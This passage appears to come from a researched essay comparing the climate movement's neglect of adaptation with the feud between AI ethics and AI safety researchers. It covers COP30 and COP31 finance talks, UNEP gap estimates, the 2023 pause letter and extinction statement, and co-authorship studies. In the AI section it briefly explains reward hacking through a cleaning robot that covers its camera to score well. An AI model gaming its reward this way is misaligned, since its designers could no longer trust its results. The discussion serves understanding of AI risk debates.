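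Governments failed again at COP31 to agree on guidance about the features of national pledges, and the item passed automatically to the next session.

### The Gates memo

Two weeks before COP30 opened in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, Microsoft co-founder Bill Gates revived the old argument in a memo titled *Three tough truths about climate*. He wrote that climate change was a serious problem but would not end civilisation, that temperature was not the best measure of progress, and that health and prosperity were the best defence. He argued that a doomsday outlook had led much of the climate community to focus too heavily on near-term emission goals, diverting resources from more effective ways to improve lives in a warming world, such as better seeds for farmers and vaccines for children.

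This is the distraction claim with mitigation as the distraction, as in the 2007 commentary by Pielke and his colleagues. Like them, Gates did not reject emission cuts. He wanted more investment in clean technology and said that every tenth of a degree of avoided warming was valuable.

Michael Oppenheimer, a climate scientist at Princeton, objected that Gates was presenting a false choice between tackling climate change and helping the poor. He also expected people who opposed all climate policy to misuse the memo. Within days President Donald Trump announced that Gates had admitted to being completely wrong and that the war on the climate "hoax" was won. Gates had made no such admission. Trump treated a call for more attention to one response as a rejection of the other, as the *Los Angeles Times* had done with Pielke in 2008.

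Gates's critics were therefore right about how some people would read him. That does not settle whether he was right about the money. Some development agencies do have to choose between emission goals and health. But the largest cuts to aid in 2025 came from the US government, which was also cutting its climate programmes, so those cuts did not shift money between health and climate. Gates had a stronger argument about priorities within a fixed aid budget, where a dollar spent on slightly reducing a poor country's emissions might save more lives if it paid for vaccines.

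### Belém

At COP30, ten years after Paris, governments adopted 59 indicators to measure progress toward the global goal on adaptation, known as the Belém Adaptation Indicators. C2ES's *Next Steps for the Belem Adaptation Indicators* (2026) welcomes them as a major milestone but notes that the rushed and politically sensitive process left some governments doubting their scientific robustness. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 10–21 November 2025* (2025) recounts that Panama, Uruguay and several other countries protested in the closing session about how the presidency had gavelled the decision through.

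Governments limited how the indicators can be used. In the text that adopted them, published by the UNFCCC, they called the indicators voluntary, "non-prescriptive" and "non-punitive", and said that nobody should use them to compare countries. Another UNFCCC extract from the decision rules out using them as a condition for funding, which protects poor countries that lack the data. It also rules out any new financial obligation, liability or compensation, which protects rich countries. The indicators can therefore help a government follow its own progress, but they cannot show which countries have fallen behind or who should pay.

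At COP 30, developing countries proposed tripling adaptation finance by 2030. Third World Network, an advocacy group that supports them, reports that developed countries vehemently opposed this until the final day. The conference's main political decision, the Global Mutirão, called for tripling it by 2035 instead. IISD's *COP 30 Outcome* criticises the delay and the lack of a specific baseline for the tripling.

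The baseline matters because a promise to triple funding sets no definite target without one. Tripling $25 billion gives $75 billion, while tripling $40 billion gives $120 billion. A finance minister in a poor country can't plan a sea wall around a target that might mean either amount.

Governments also ended almost three years of deadlock over national adaptation plans. Third World Network blames the delay largely on rich states, which had resisted any wording that affirmed a duty to pay for the plans.

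### Antalya

Talks in Bonn, Germany, in June 2026 failed to settle adaptation funding (Carbon Brief, *Bonn climate talks*, 2026), and the dispute moved on to COP31 in Antalya, Turkey. There the G77 and China asked for a baseline and a path towards the tripled sum. Developed countries proposed an option labelled "No text", under which the decision on the global goal would not mention adaptation finance. The G77 and China called this unacceptable, according to another Third World Network report (Hong, *Parties clash over adaptation finance re*, 2026).

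Developing countries also hoped to put a $120 billion target into the Antalya Pact, the conference's overall political statement. On 19 November the presidency released a second draft that no longer contained the target or any mention of fossil fuels, according to Carbon Brief. A draft from the early hours of 22 November, UNFCCC's *Presidency-led Party-driven cover decision* (2026), included generous language on adaptation. It recognised the urgency of more action and support for adaptation as well as mitigation, encouraged more help for national adaptation plans, and noted "with concern" the gap between climate finance and needs, particularly for adaptation in developing countries.

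None of this wording took effect, because the pact collapsed a few hours later when the European Union, the United Kingdom and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected it. The immediate dispute was about mitigation. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to the transition away from fossil fuels. They write for Third World Network and rely partly on unnamed sources. In their account, many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on adaptation finance.

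Developing countries were divided, so the dispute was not simply between rich states that wanted mitigation and poor ones that wanted adaptation. Some of the most exposed countries sided with the EU, because a low island needs emission cuts as well as sea walls. Many other developing countries would not accept fossil-fuel language that they thought might hurt their economies. The need for consensus had helped developing countries in Paris, but here it allowed a minority to block a text that contained much of what those countries wanted on adaptation.

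Countries still agreed on the more technical decisions. The presidency counted 36 agreed items, including the global goal on adaptation, national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund. The draft decision on the global goal, UNFCCC's *Global goal on adaptation* (2026), dated 19 November, shows how much work the indicators still needed. It invited countries to test them voluntarily and report any problems by the end of August 2027. It also set up a task force to write a factsheet and guidance for each of the 59 indicators and to identify those that nobody yet knows how to measure. Negotiators had still not agreed on how to choose the experts. Delegates approved further work on the indicators, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*.

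Developing countries also secured a work programme on climate finance for 2027 and 2028. Governments will use it to discuss Article 9 of the Paris Agreement, including what developed countries must provide. Palmuu (2026), in *Climate finance work programme successfully secured over 2027-2028*, calls this a big win over firm resistance, but the programme guarantees only discussion.

The Adaptation Fund, created at Marrakech under the Kyoto Protocol, will now serve only the Paris Agreement, and developing countries will keep a majority on its 17-member board. Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31's Adaptation Fund receives lackluster support from wealthy nations* reported that new pledges at Antalya came to just $50.2 million. The United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, France and Italy pledged nothing, and neither did Australia, which shared the presidency of the conference.

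## What the neglect of adaptation cost

Because adaptation was neglected for so long, countries started late and with too little money, and people suffered harm that earlier measures would have prevented. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates the funding shortfall every year, and the dates of plans and projects roughly show how much time was lost. Nobody has counted the avoidable harm worldwide, so the best evidence comes from individual countries.

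### Lost time

No country had a national adaptation policy until 2002, ten years after governments adopted the UNFCCC. Carbon Brief's *Five charts which explain the 'gap' in finance for climate adaptation* (2025) reports this date from UNEP's Adaptation Gap Report 2025. Planning sped up between 2011 and 2021 and then slowed. By August 2025, 172 countries had at least one adaptation plan, strategy or policy, but in 36 of them the plans had expired or were out of date. Another 25 countries, mostly developing ones, had none.

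Some of the poorest countries planned adaptation projects and then waited for money. Singh and Bose report that by March 2017, 20 projects from the lists begun at Marrakech had passed technical review, but the Least Developed Countries Fund did not yet have the $126.3 million to pay for them.

How much of the delay was due to neglect is a matter of judgement. Governments agreed on their three stages of adaptation in 1995, created the first funds in 2001 and made adaptation a separate part of the talks in 2007. Many places were already badly prepared for ordinary floods, so useful work could have started in 1995 without better climate projections. If the delay is counted from then, the UNFCCC lost between six and twelve years.

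### Missing money

In its 2025 report, UNEP estimated that developing countries would need $310 billion to $365 billion a year for adaptation by 2035. In 2023 they received $26 billion in international public finance, down from $28 billion the year before. The shortfall, which UNEP calls the adaptation finance gap, is $284 billion to $339 billion a year.

The lower estimate of need comes from models. UNEP's *Adaptation Finance Gap Update 2023* (2023) explains how researchers made an earlier estimate of this kind. For each sector, such as coasts or river floods, they projected the damage from climate change and estimated the cost of measures to reduce it. They then added up the costs. For coasts, one model gave a cost for developing countries of about $56 billion a year in the 2020s, and another gave about $20 billion. The total for all sectors was $240 billion a year, within a range of $130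 billion to $415 billion.

The size of the adaptation gap also depends partly on the goal researchers choose, since the global goal on adaptation has no numerical target. A port city might keep its flood defences at today's standard, or strengthen them so that flood damage stays the same share of its economy. The most expensive option is to stop the damage from rising at all, even as the city grows. UNEP's central figure for river floods, $54 billion a year, is based on keeping damage constant as a share of the economy.

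The higher estimate, $365 billion, is based on what governments say they need. Researchers collected the costs listed in 97 national adaptation plans and climate pledges and extrapolated them to all 155 developing countries. The listed costs may be too high, because governments hoping for funding have a reason to ask for a lot, or too low, because ministries with few staff may overlook some risks. Two very different methods gave similar totals, which is mildly reassuring.

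The $26 billion leaves out private money and whatever developing countries spend themselves. If the port city pays for a sea wall out of local taxes, the wall counts towards the need but the payment does not count towards the flow, so the gap overstates how much adaptation is unfunded. On the other hand, much of the $26 billion has to be repaid. Loans and other debt made up 58 per cent of international adaptation finance on average in 2022 and 2023.

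The estimates of need are incomplete too. They exclude what businesses must spend to protect themselves, which could almost double the total, according to allAfrica (2026). They also exclude the damage that remains after adaptation. In 2023, UNEP modelled that damage at several hundred billion dollars a year on the coasts of developing countries alone.

UNEP published its 2026 report on 4 November, five days before COP31 opened. The main figures changed little:

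| | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly need by 2035, before inflation | $310–365 billion | about $305 billion |
| Yearly need by 2035, after inflation | $440–520 billion | $420 billion |
| International public finance, latest year | $26 billion (2023) | $28.2–31.7 billion (2024) |

Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) puts the increase between 2023 and 2024 at only $1 billion, not the $2 billion or more that the bottom row suggests, so the 2026 report must start from a higher figure for 2023 than the earlier one did. Reuters' *Rich countries fall far short on climate adaptation funding, UN says* (2026) mentions needs of both $305 billion and $420 billion without connecting them, but a Greenpeace statement makes clear that $420 billion is the $305 billion figure adjusted for inflation. If governments keep their promise to triple adaptation finance by 2035, it will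 reach $85 billion to $120 billion a year, or 20 to 29 per cent of the $420 billion needed.

In 2025 UNEP expected rich countries to miss their target of $40 billion in adaptation finance for that year. In 2026 it thought they might have met the target after all, because development banks had probably increased their funding significantly.

Mitigation still gets far more money than adaptation, which received 26 per cent of international climate finance between 2011 and 2020. Even the Green Climate Fund, whose founding rules call for a balance, had by July 2018 put 46 per cent of its money into mitigation and 32 per cent into adaptation, with the rest going to projects that served both. The split is much more uneven when domestic and private spending are included. In *Global Landscape of Climate Finance 2023*, the research group Climate Policy Initiative counted about $1.27 trillion a year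 of climate finance in 2021 and 2022. About nine-tenths went to mitigation and 5 per cent, or $63 billion, to adaptation. Part of that difference comes from record-keeping, since a solar farm is easy to identify as climate spending, while a family that raises the floor of its house seldom reports it.

The countries most at risk get little adaptation finance. In 2022 and 2023, it came to about $9 a person in the least developed countries and $20 in small island states. Funding for both groups has fallen since peaking in 2022.

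### Avoidable harm

Bangladesh offers clear evidence that preparation saves lives. In November 1970 a cyclone flooded the low coast of what was then East Pakistan and killed between 300,000 and 500,000 people. Soon after independence, the government and the Red Cross set up a programme in which volunteers carried storm warnings from village to village. But there were still far too few shelters when another severe cyclone struck in 1991, and about 138,000 people died. The country then built many more shelters. Cyclone Sidr, which struck in 2007 with winds roughly as strong as those of 1991, killed about 4,200 people.

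*Reduced death rates from cyclones in Bangladesh* (Haque et al., 2012) credits the decline mainly to warnings, shelters, evacuation plans, embankments and greater public awareness. Some of the decline was probably luck, since Sidr came ashore near a large mangrove forest, which weakened the surge, while the 1991 storm hit a more exposed part of the coast. Bangladesh had also become richer, with sturdier houses and better roads.

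A comparison within a single storm avoids most of these problems. *Risk factors for mortality in the Bangladesh cyclone of 1991* (Bern et al., 1993) reports a survey covering 1,123 people. Nearly 22 per cent of those who did not reach a brick or concrete building died, while everyone who reached one survived. The sample was not random, and people who got to a solid building may have been fitter or lived closer to one, but these differences probably do not explain the whole result.

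Bangladesh began this work as disaster preparedness two decades before the UNFCCC existed, and did not need a climate projection to justify it. The case shows how much early protection can achieve, but it cannot show how many people died elsewhere because climate negotiators neglected adaptation. The demand for compensation cannot show this either. The new loss and damage fund received requests for $2.8 billion in its first funding round and had $342 million to give, but some of those losses would have happened even with sea walls and shelters.

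### Why the money is missing

Singh and Bose mainly blame the donors, and they have good evidence. The United States pledged $3 billion to the Green Climate Fund but had paid only $1 billion by 2018. That year it also opposed basing the next round of fundraising on what developing countries needed. The Adaptation Fund was supposed to get most of its money from a 2 per cent levy on carbon credits from emission-cutting projects in developing countries, so in effect those countries were paying for their own adaptation. When the market for the credits crashed, the fund had to depend on voluntary donations.

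Advocates' resistance fits the timing less well. Al Gore had changed his mind about adaptation by 2008, and governments gave it the same priority as mitigation in 2010. If resistance had been the main obstacle, adaptation's share of climate finance should have risen towards half, but it averaged about a quarter over the following decade. In 2023 adaptation finance fell even though climate finance as a whole rose. UNEP attributes the fall to development banks, which supplied more than half of the money for adaptation.

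Donors spent more on mitigation than on adaptation, which a general unwillingness to pay cannot explain. One likely reason is self-interest. If Germany helps India close a coal plant, Germans get some of the benefit, whereas a sea wall in the Maldives protects only the Maldives.

Mitigation also attracts investors more easily. A solar farm can repay a loan by selling electricity, but a sea wall produces nothing to sell, and it protects residents whether they pay or not. Watkiss and Butera, in *The Adaptation Finance Gap, the New Collective Quantified Goal on Climate Finance*, estimate that private investors could realistically provide $50 billion a year, or 15 to 20 per cent of what developing countries' adaptation plans require. In 2023 they provided about $5 billion. Private investment also has to be repaid, often by the country or the households it was meant to help.

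Adaptation is also hard to measure. Donors can compare mitigation projects by tonnes of carbon dioxide, but they have no common unit for comparing a drought project in Ethiopia with a flood project in Peru. It can even be hard to tell whether a project counts as adaptation. At the Green Climate Fund, board members from developed countries objected to an Ethiopian drought project and a Bangladeshi project for women and girls because they saw both as ordinary development. The objections delayed both projects, and the fund approved the Ethiopian one in October 2017 and a reworked Bangladeshi one in 2018. Pielke had described this kind of obstacle in 2005. Still, donors pay for schools and clinics without a common measure of success, so weak metrics were probably a convenient reason to refuse as well as a real difficulty.

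Some of the obstacles are in the recipient countries. UNEP reports that many governments lack the staff to handle complicated applications or the institutions to turn a plan into a project. More money would help with both, but not immediately.

Rich countries have agreed to lead in raising $300 billion a year by 2035 for mitigation and adaptation together. UNEP projects that adaptation would receive $78 billion of this at its historical share of 26 per cent, and $166 billion, more than half, in the most favourable scenario. The larger sum would greatly help the people it reached, but it would close only about a fifth to a quarter of the gap that the smaller one would leave, so most of the shortfall would remain even if everyone who favoured mitigation changed their mind.

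Advocates may have affected the total amount of climate funding as well as how it was split between mitigation and adaptation. Rich governments found it easier to avoid paying for adaptation while the environmental groups that might have shamed them into it kept quiet. No one has measured how much difference that pressure would have made, so any figure for the advocates' share of the blame would be a guess. The timing suggests that their resistance mainly delayed adaptation before 2007, and that donors' interests and the lack of a financial return explain most of today's funding shortfall.

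### Did silence help mitigation?

Little evidence suggests that keeping quiet about adaptation protected support for emission cuts. Emissions rose throughout the 1990s, and the United States rejected the Kyoto Protocol in 2001, before adaptation had become a serious part of the talks. The Paris Agreement of 2015, which finally drew emission pledges from almost every country, devoted an article to adaptation.

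None of this proves that staying silent about adaptation was useless. Emissions might have risen even faster if campaigners had spent the 1990s talking about measures such as sea walls, and there is no way to know. Opinion experiments can test whether hearing about adaptation weakens support for emission cuts, but not what a government would have conceded at Kyoto if campaigners had discussed it more.

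If Wigley was right about how slowly the Kyoto Protocol would work, silence about adaptation could not have protected anyone from the storms of the 1990s or 2000s. Any benefit would have gone to later generations, while the people who went without protection already lived on exposed coasts.

Much deeper cuts than Kyoto's would have been very valuable, and a defender of the advocates could argue that Kyoto was meant as a first step and might have led to them with American support. But the US Senate's stated objection was to a treaty that demanded nothing of developing countries, and keeping quiet about adaptation did nothing to address that objection.

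## How AI ethics and AI safety became separate camps

People in AI ethics and AI safety have quarrelled openly in letters, editorials and newspaper interviews, whereas climate advocates who distrusted adaptation mostly kept quiet about it. Yet the two AI communities seldom mention each other in their research papers. They began with different questions and for years had little reason to meet.

### Different starting points

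The fear behind AI safety is nearly as old as AI research. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good predicted that a machine more intelligent than any human could design better machines, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He wrote that such a machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

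Baum (2018), in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence*, describes how most researchers turned to narrow systems that did one job well after human-level AI failed to arrive as predicted. Some avoided working on human-level AI because they feared losing respectability. Philosophers and cosmologists became interested in very advanced AI instead. Many of them reasoned that future people matter as much as living people and could far outnumber them. On that view, the most important issues are those that could change the whole human future, which may include AI, nuclear war and climate change.

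The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought this concern to a wide audience with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Two years later, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a paper by a group of machine-learning researchers, turned it into five engineering problems. One is reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score without doing what its designers wanted. For example, a cleaning robot that gets points for seeing no mess might cover its camera. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) trace much of the field's technical agenda to the *Concrete Problems* paper. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources, has also strongly influenced the field.

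AI ethics grew out of concern about systems that companies and governments were already using. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru showed that commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph made far more mistakes with dark-skinned women than with light-skinned men. Researchers in this tradition tend to trace such failures to the society that produced the data and the companies that sold the product, so they look for remedies in law and institutions as well as in better code.

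Baum found it ironic that people who oppose racial bias in criminal sentencing and people who set that bias aside to focus on the far future both appeal to the principle that all lives count equally. The second group extends the principle to people not yet born.

### The blind spot

In October 2016, Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Ryan Calo, a law professor, published *There is a blind spot in AI research* in *Nature*. They had helped to organise four White House workshops on AI that year. They pointed out that hospitals, courts and employers were already using AI systems without an agreed way to assess the lasting effects on the people concerned. Judges, for instance, relied on software to predict which defendants would reoffend. ProPublica had found that the software was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as future reoffenders as it was white defendants.

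Another of Crawford and Calo's cases shows why they thought technical fixes were insufficient. A program that predicted complications from pneumonia worked well in most situations, but it recommended sending patients with asthma home, even though they were at high risk. The hospital had always sent these patients to intensive care, so they rarely appeared in the records of people who had needed further treatment. An engineer might correct the program's objective or data, but Crawford and Calo also wanted someone to examine the hospital's guidelines, and the insurance policies that shaped its records.

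They described three usual responses to worries about AI: following rules and best practice, building users' values into a design, and running thought experiments. They called all three valuable but insufficient, even together. They wrote that thought experiments had dominated public debate, above all the idea of a superintelligence that rules or destroys humanity.

The summary printed above the article went further and stated that fears about the future were "distracting researchers" from the risks of systems in use. The article makes a good case that those risks were neglected, but it offers no evidence that fear of superintelligence was the cause. Baum's account suggests instead that they were neglected because many computer scientists thought the effects of their work on society were somebody else's responsibility.

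Crawford put the charge more bluntly in *The New York Times* the same year. She called warnings about superintelligence hand-wringing that distracted from sexism and racism in algorithms already in use, and wrote that these warnings had attracted millions of dollars and many conferences.

Baum called the two sides "presentists" and "futurists". His presentists were broader than today's AI ethics community, because they included people who simply wanted to get on with building AI. The AI researcher Andrew Ng compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Another researcher, Oren Etzioni, suggested that AI more than 25 years away was not worth attention, and Stuart Russell and Allan Dafoe replied that it could be. Forecasts have since shortened so much that few people would now frame the disagreement this way.

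Each side already had reason to feel neglected. Many speakers at the White House events urged officials to concentrate on short-term concerns, and Baum thought policymakers were more receptive to presentists. Futurists had celebrity support and much of the press attention. Baum thought the quarrel was a poor use of energy, since both sides cared how AI affected society and many AI researchers did not.

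### The pause letter

The dispute became much more bitter in 2023, partly because of earlier events at Google. In late 2020 Gebru, then co-head of the company's AI ethics team, wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* with the linguist Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell. The paper warned against rushing to build ever larger language models without considering the risks. It contributed to Google's decision to fire Gebru, according to Fortune (2023).

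In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), which eventually gathered 31,810 signatures. It called on all AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and on governments to step in if the companies did not. The letter asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over fulfilling jobs and eventually replace humanity. It also called for audits, liability for harm caused by AI, and watermarks to identify machine-made text and images.

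The first work the letter cited was *Stochastic Parrots*, whose four authors responded within days. They agreed with several of the letter's recommendations, including watermarking, but wrote that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed those recommendations. Fox Business quoted the passage in *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. Bender said that their paper had never been about AI becoming too powerful.

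Their main complaint was about responsibility. According to *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by the Distributed AI Research Institute, which Gebru had by then founded, the harms of AI follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. If a hiring program rejects qualified women, one company chose to sell it and another chose to use it. Talk of "powerful digital minds" can make such a harm look like the machine's doing and draw attention away from both companies.

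They also objected to who was setting the priorities. In Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, Mitchell said that ignoring harms happening now was "a privilege that some of us don't have." Reuters noted that Elon Musk's foundation was a major donor to the institute. Bristow and colleagues report a related complaint, that wealthy and highly educated men are over-represented in AI safety and claim to speak for all of humanity, although they are unlikely to be hurt by an algorithm that denies people loans or benefits.

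The Future of Life Institute answered its critics in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023). It listed discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power among its concerns, and pointed to its support for the European Union's AI Act and for limits on autonomous weapons. It wrote that present and future harms were "not mutually exclusive challenges". In response to the charge of hype, it said that AI might match humans at almost any task sooner than many people expected, and that this would have profound consequences.

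The two sides, then, were close on policy but disagreed about which story should justify it. AI Snake Oil's article *A misleading open letter about sci-fi AI dangers ignores the real risks* took a similar position to the *Stochastic Parrots* response. It accepted that misinformation, lost jobs and safety were real concerns, but argued that the letter had misdescribed them.

### The extinction statement

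Two months later, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) added that it was crucial to deal with the harm AI was already doing, but the statement itself mentioned only extinction.

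One reply, *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), appeared the next day. It asked whether the signatories thought that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone. If so, it argued, the executives among them should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments, and the researchers should call for these systems to be eliminated instead of trying to make them safe. Since they were doing neither, they presumably did not believe the danger was so close.

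This is a fair challenge to the executives, but a weaker one to Hinton and Bengio, who did not run AI companies. The Future of Life Institute had already suggested in the executives' defense that their companies might want a pause but keep going because their rivals would. That may be true, but it also conveniently allows a company to warn about a product and go on building it.

That summer, Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna replied in Scientific American that the real threat from AI was wrongful arrests, wage theft by software that manages workers, and discrimination in housing and health care. The best reason to put these harms first is that they have identifiable victims, so recognizing them doesn't require a forecast.

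Some safety researchers agreed that present harms deserved more attention. Brauner and Chan (2023) defended the statement in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* but argued that people should also talk about these harms.

### Whom the warnings serve

In June 2023, the *Nature* editorial *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today* argued that the idea of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to compete for it, which attracts investment to AI companies and weakens the case for regulating them. The editorial also criticized talk of such a machine for letting a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the discussion.

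Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) later took the argument about companies further in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They point out that a company loses nothing by worrying about superintelligence, because it keeps its profits if AI remains controllable, and profits no longer matter if AI destroys humanity. A rule against discriminatory hiring software, by contrast, would cost the company money this year. A company that pays for research on the distant danger can therefore look responsible while avoiding accountability for nearer ones.

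Many of the people who warn about extinction want things that would hurt the AI companies. The six-month pause in training that the Future of Life Institute called for would have been expensive for OpenAI, and the institute has since gone further. Its September 2025 *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, which the leading companies are trying to build, until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. The statement has more than 134,000 signatures.

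The charge is therefore stronger against the executives than against the warnings. The one-sentence statement didn't commit the executives to anything, and none of the leading companies paused. But a warning can be useful to a company and still be true. Similarly, in the climate dispute, cities still needed sea walls even though opponents of emission cuts used adaptation as an excuse for delay.

### The low bar

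Bristow and colleagues report that many people in AI safety, in turn, think the AI ethics community dismisses the danger of uncontrollable AI as a religion or a fetish, without a sound argument. People in AI safety point out that AI is improving unpredictably fast and that nobody knows how to make sure its goals are compatible with human ones. If they are right, working only on biased algorithms is like rearranging deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Environmentalists once made much the same comparison about adaptation.

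The philosopher Huw Price developed the most careful version of this complaint in response to the *Nature* editorial. Price and Connelly posted a draft, *Nature and the Machines* (2023), within a month, and Price published the final paper, *Big bang, low bar*, in 2024. His principle is that the worse a possible disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. Emergency room doctors already work this way. They treat many people for suspected heart attacks who turn out to be well, because missing a real heart attack is much worse than treating a healthy person.

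Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 and killed its crew of seven. Engineers had warned the day before that cold weather could make the rubber seals in the booster rockets fail, and their managers overruled them. NASA's management said it aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches, while its engineers put the actual risk at about one in 100. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in 10 million flights. Price suggests that rate as a crude upper limit for the risk people should accept from AI that could kill everyone. Even at that limit, the expected loss among eight billion people would be 800 lives.

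Anyone who wants to set the risk aside therefore has to be extremely sure it is negligible. Price called the dismissal by *Nature*'s editors "little short of reckless." He did not think they had the expertise to be that sure, especially when leading scientists such as Russell disagreed with them.

One objection is that anyone could demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. Price accepts this worry in general but replies that experts' estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny. He also accepts that these estimates are rough, as were those for the *Challenger*, because nobody has run large trials in either case.

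Price's argument is a good reason not to dismiss existential risk, but it gives little guidance on how to divide a budget. The editors could accept all of it and still think existential risk was getting too much space compared with bias or surveillance. Price acknowledges that time and money are limited and recommends studying both kinds of risk together. He treats the editors' suspicion of the companies mainly as an attack on motives, which he thinks good safety procedures should ignore unless it affects the credibility of the advice. He sets the suspicion aside too quickly, because some of the people giving the advice were running the companies.

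### The ideas behind general intelligence

In 2024 Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres examined the ideas behind the warnings. Many companies say they want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as a system that can match people at almost any intellectual task. Gebru and Torres asked why anyone had adopted this goal. In *The TESCREAL Bundle*, they traced it to a family of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that our effects on the far future should dominate our decisions. "TESCREAL" is an acronym for seven of these movements. They argued that the movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics and have kept some of its prejudices.

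If Gebru and Torres are right, the people who promise utopia from AGI and the people who warn of extinction are closer to each other than to their critics, because both treat AGI's arrival as the most important event in history. Gebru and Torres think researchers should reject the attempt to build AGI and build systems for defined tasks instead. Nobody can write a complete safety test for a system that is supposed to do everything, whereas engineers can test one that reads X-rays because they know what it should do.

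Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, questions whether the label explains anything. Other critics, cited by Bristow and colleagues, object that it lumps together distinct ideas, and that preventing a catastrophe is worthwhile whatever else its advocates believe. The last objection is convincing. An ugly ancestry would be a reason to examine the movements' assumptions about whose lives matter, but it would not make a dangerous machine less dangerous. The argument about testing is stronger because it doesn't depend on anyone's history. Many people in AI safety could accept it, since they also think nobody yet knows how to make such a system safe.

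AlgorithmWatch's 2025 paper has a more conciliatory tone. Loi and colleagues write that they take long-term risks seriously but object to treating AGI as the only subject. They make three main criticisms. People who call AGI inevitable present a choice about which technology to build as a fact everyone must plan around. Estimates of extinction risk come from surveys of opinion and look more precise than they are. And calculations that include all future generations leave no room for other concerns.

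If a trillion people could live in the future, a 1 per cent chance that they never exist counts the same as losing 10 billion lives, more than the number of people alive today. By this calculation, no present injustice can matter as much. Loi and colleagues conclude that genuine dialogue will remain impossible as long as people in AI safety reason this way, because their method is designed to override the concerns of people in AI ethics.

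But the case for AI safety does not depend on counting a trillion future people. A 1 per cent chance of killing everyone now alive amounts to 80 million expected deaths, and Price's argument is mainly about people alive today. A disagreement about rights would remain, since Loi and colleagues do not think that benefits elsewhere, however large, can outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights. They also suggest that violations of rights could lead to catastrophe by weakening democracies until they can no longer cooperate against any large threat.

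Their paper argues that AGI gets too much attention and money, noting, for example, that the foundation Open Philanthropy had directed $336 million to AI safety research. By then governments were already talking less about extinction. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* records that policymakers moved away from the subject at the Paris AI summit in early 2025, after focusing on safety at the two previous summits. It welcomes this shift for the time being because resources are limited and other risks are more urgent, but insists that policymakers still need to understand the existential threat.

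### Who works with whom

Letters and editorials come from a few prominent people, so they are poor evidence of how most researchers behave. Two teams have tried to measure that behavior using research papers.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. They drew up 114 keywords for AI safety, such as "reward hacking", and 102 for AI ethics, such as "algorithmic bias". They kept papers that matched at least one keyword and then had a language model remove those that were about something else. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

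Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its safety keyword matches by its total keyword matches. Papers with only safety keywords scored 1 and papers with only ethics keywords scored 0. They called these papers pure and everything in between mixed. The two fields were almost the same size, with 2,874 pure safety papers and 2,959 pure ethics papers. Another 609 papers were mixed.

They then looked at who had written papers together. Their main measure was homophily, defined here as the share of co-author links that join two people from the same camp. It was 83.1 per cent, compared with the roughly 50 per cent expected if camp made no difference to the choice of co-authors. For every 100 links between the camps, their figures imply about 277 within AI safety and 214 within AI ethics.

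That is a wide separation, but it is hard to interpret because it depends on how Roytburg and Miller treated mixed authors. For this part of the study, they used the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection, and classed 51 per cent of them as mixed, 27 per cent as pure safety and 22 per cent as pure ethics. The published homophily figures are consistent with each other only if every linked author is counted in one camp or the other, so Roytburg and Miller seem to have either left the mixed authors out of this calculation or assigned each of them to a camp.

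The 51 per cent is misleading too, because the scoring makes it easy to count as mixed. An author's score combines the keywords from all their papers, so someone with nine papers on fairness and one that mentions a single safety keyword is mixed. The chance of a match rises with every paper, and only about 9 per cent of authors with a single paper were mixed. The keyword lists also overlap in meaning. "Interpretability" and "AI transparency" are safety keywords, while "transparency" is an ethics keyword, and the safety list includes general words such as "testing" and "validation". Some of the mixed authors must work in both fields, but many may only have used a common word.

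Roytburg and Miller also concluded that the connection between the camps depends on very few people. In their abstract, they attribute more than 85 per cent of the connections to 5 per cent of papers, but their detailed results are for authors. They took pairs of researchers from opposite camps and found the shortest chain of co-authors linking each pair. The best-connected 5 per cent of authors appeared on 88.1 per cent of these chains.

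This apparent fragility is mostly what one would expect from any network in which a few people have many co-authors. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the camp labels at random, the top 5 per cent still appeared on 86.4 per cent of the chains, so the camps explain little of the concentration.

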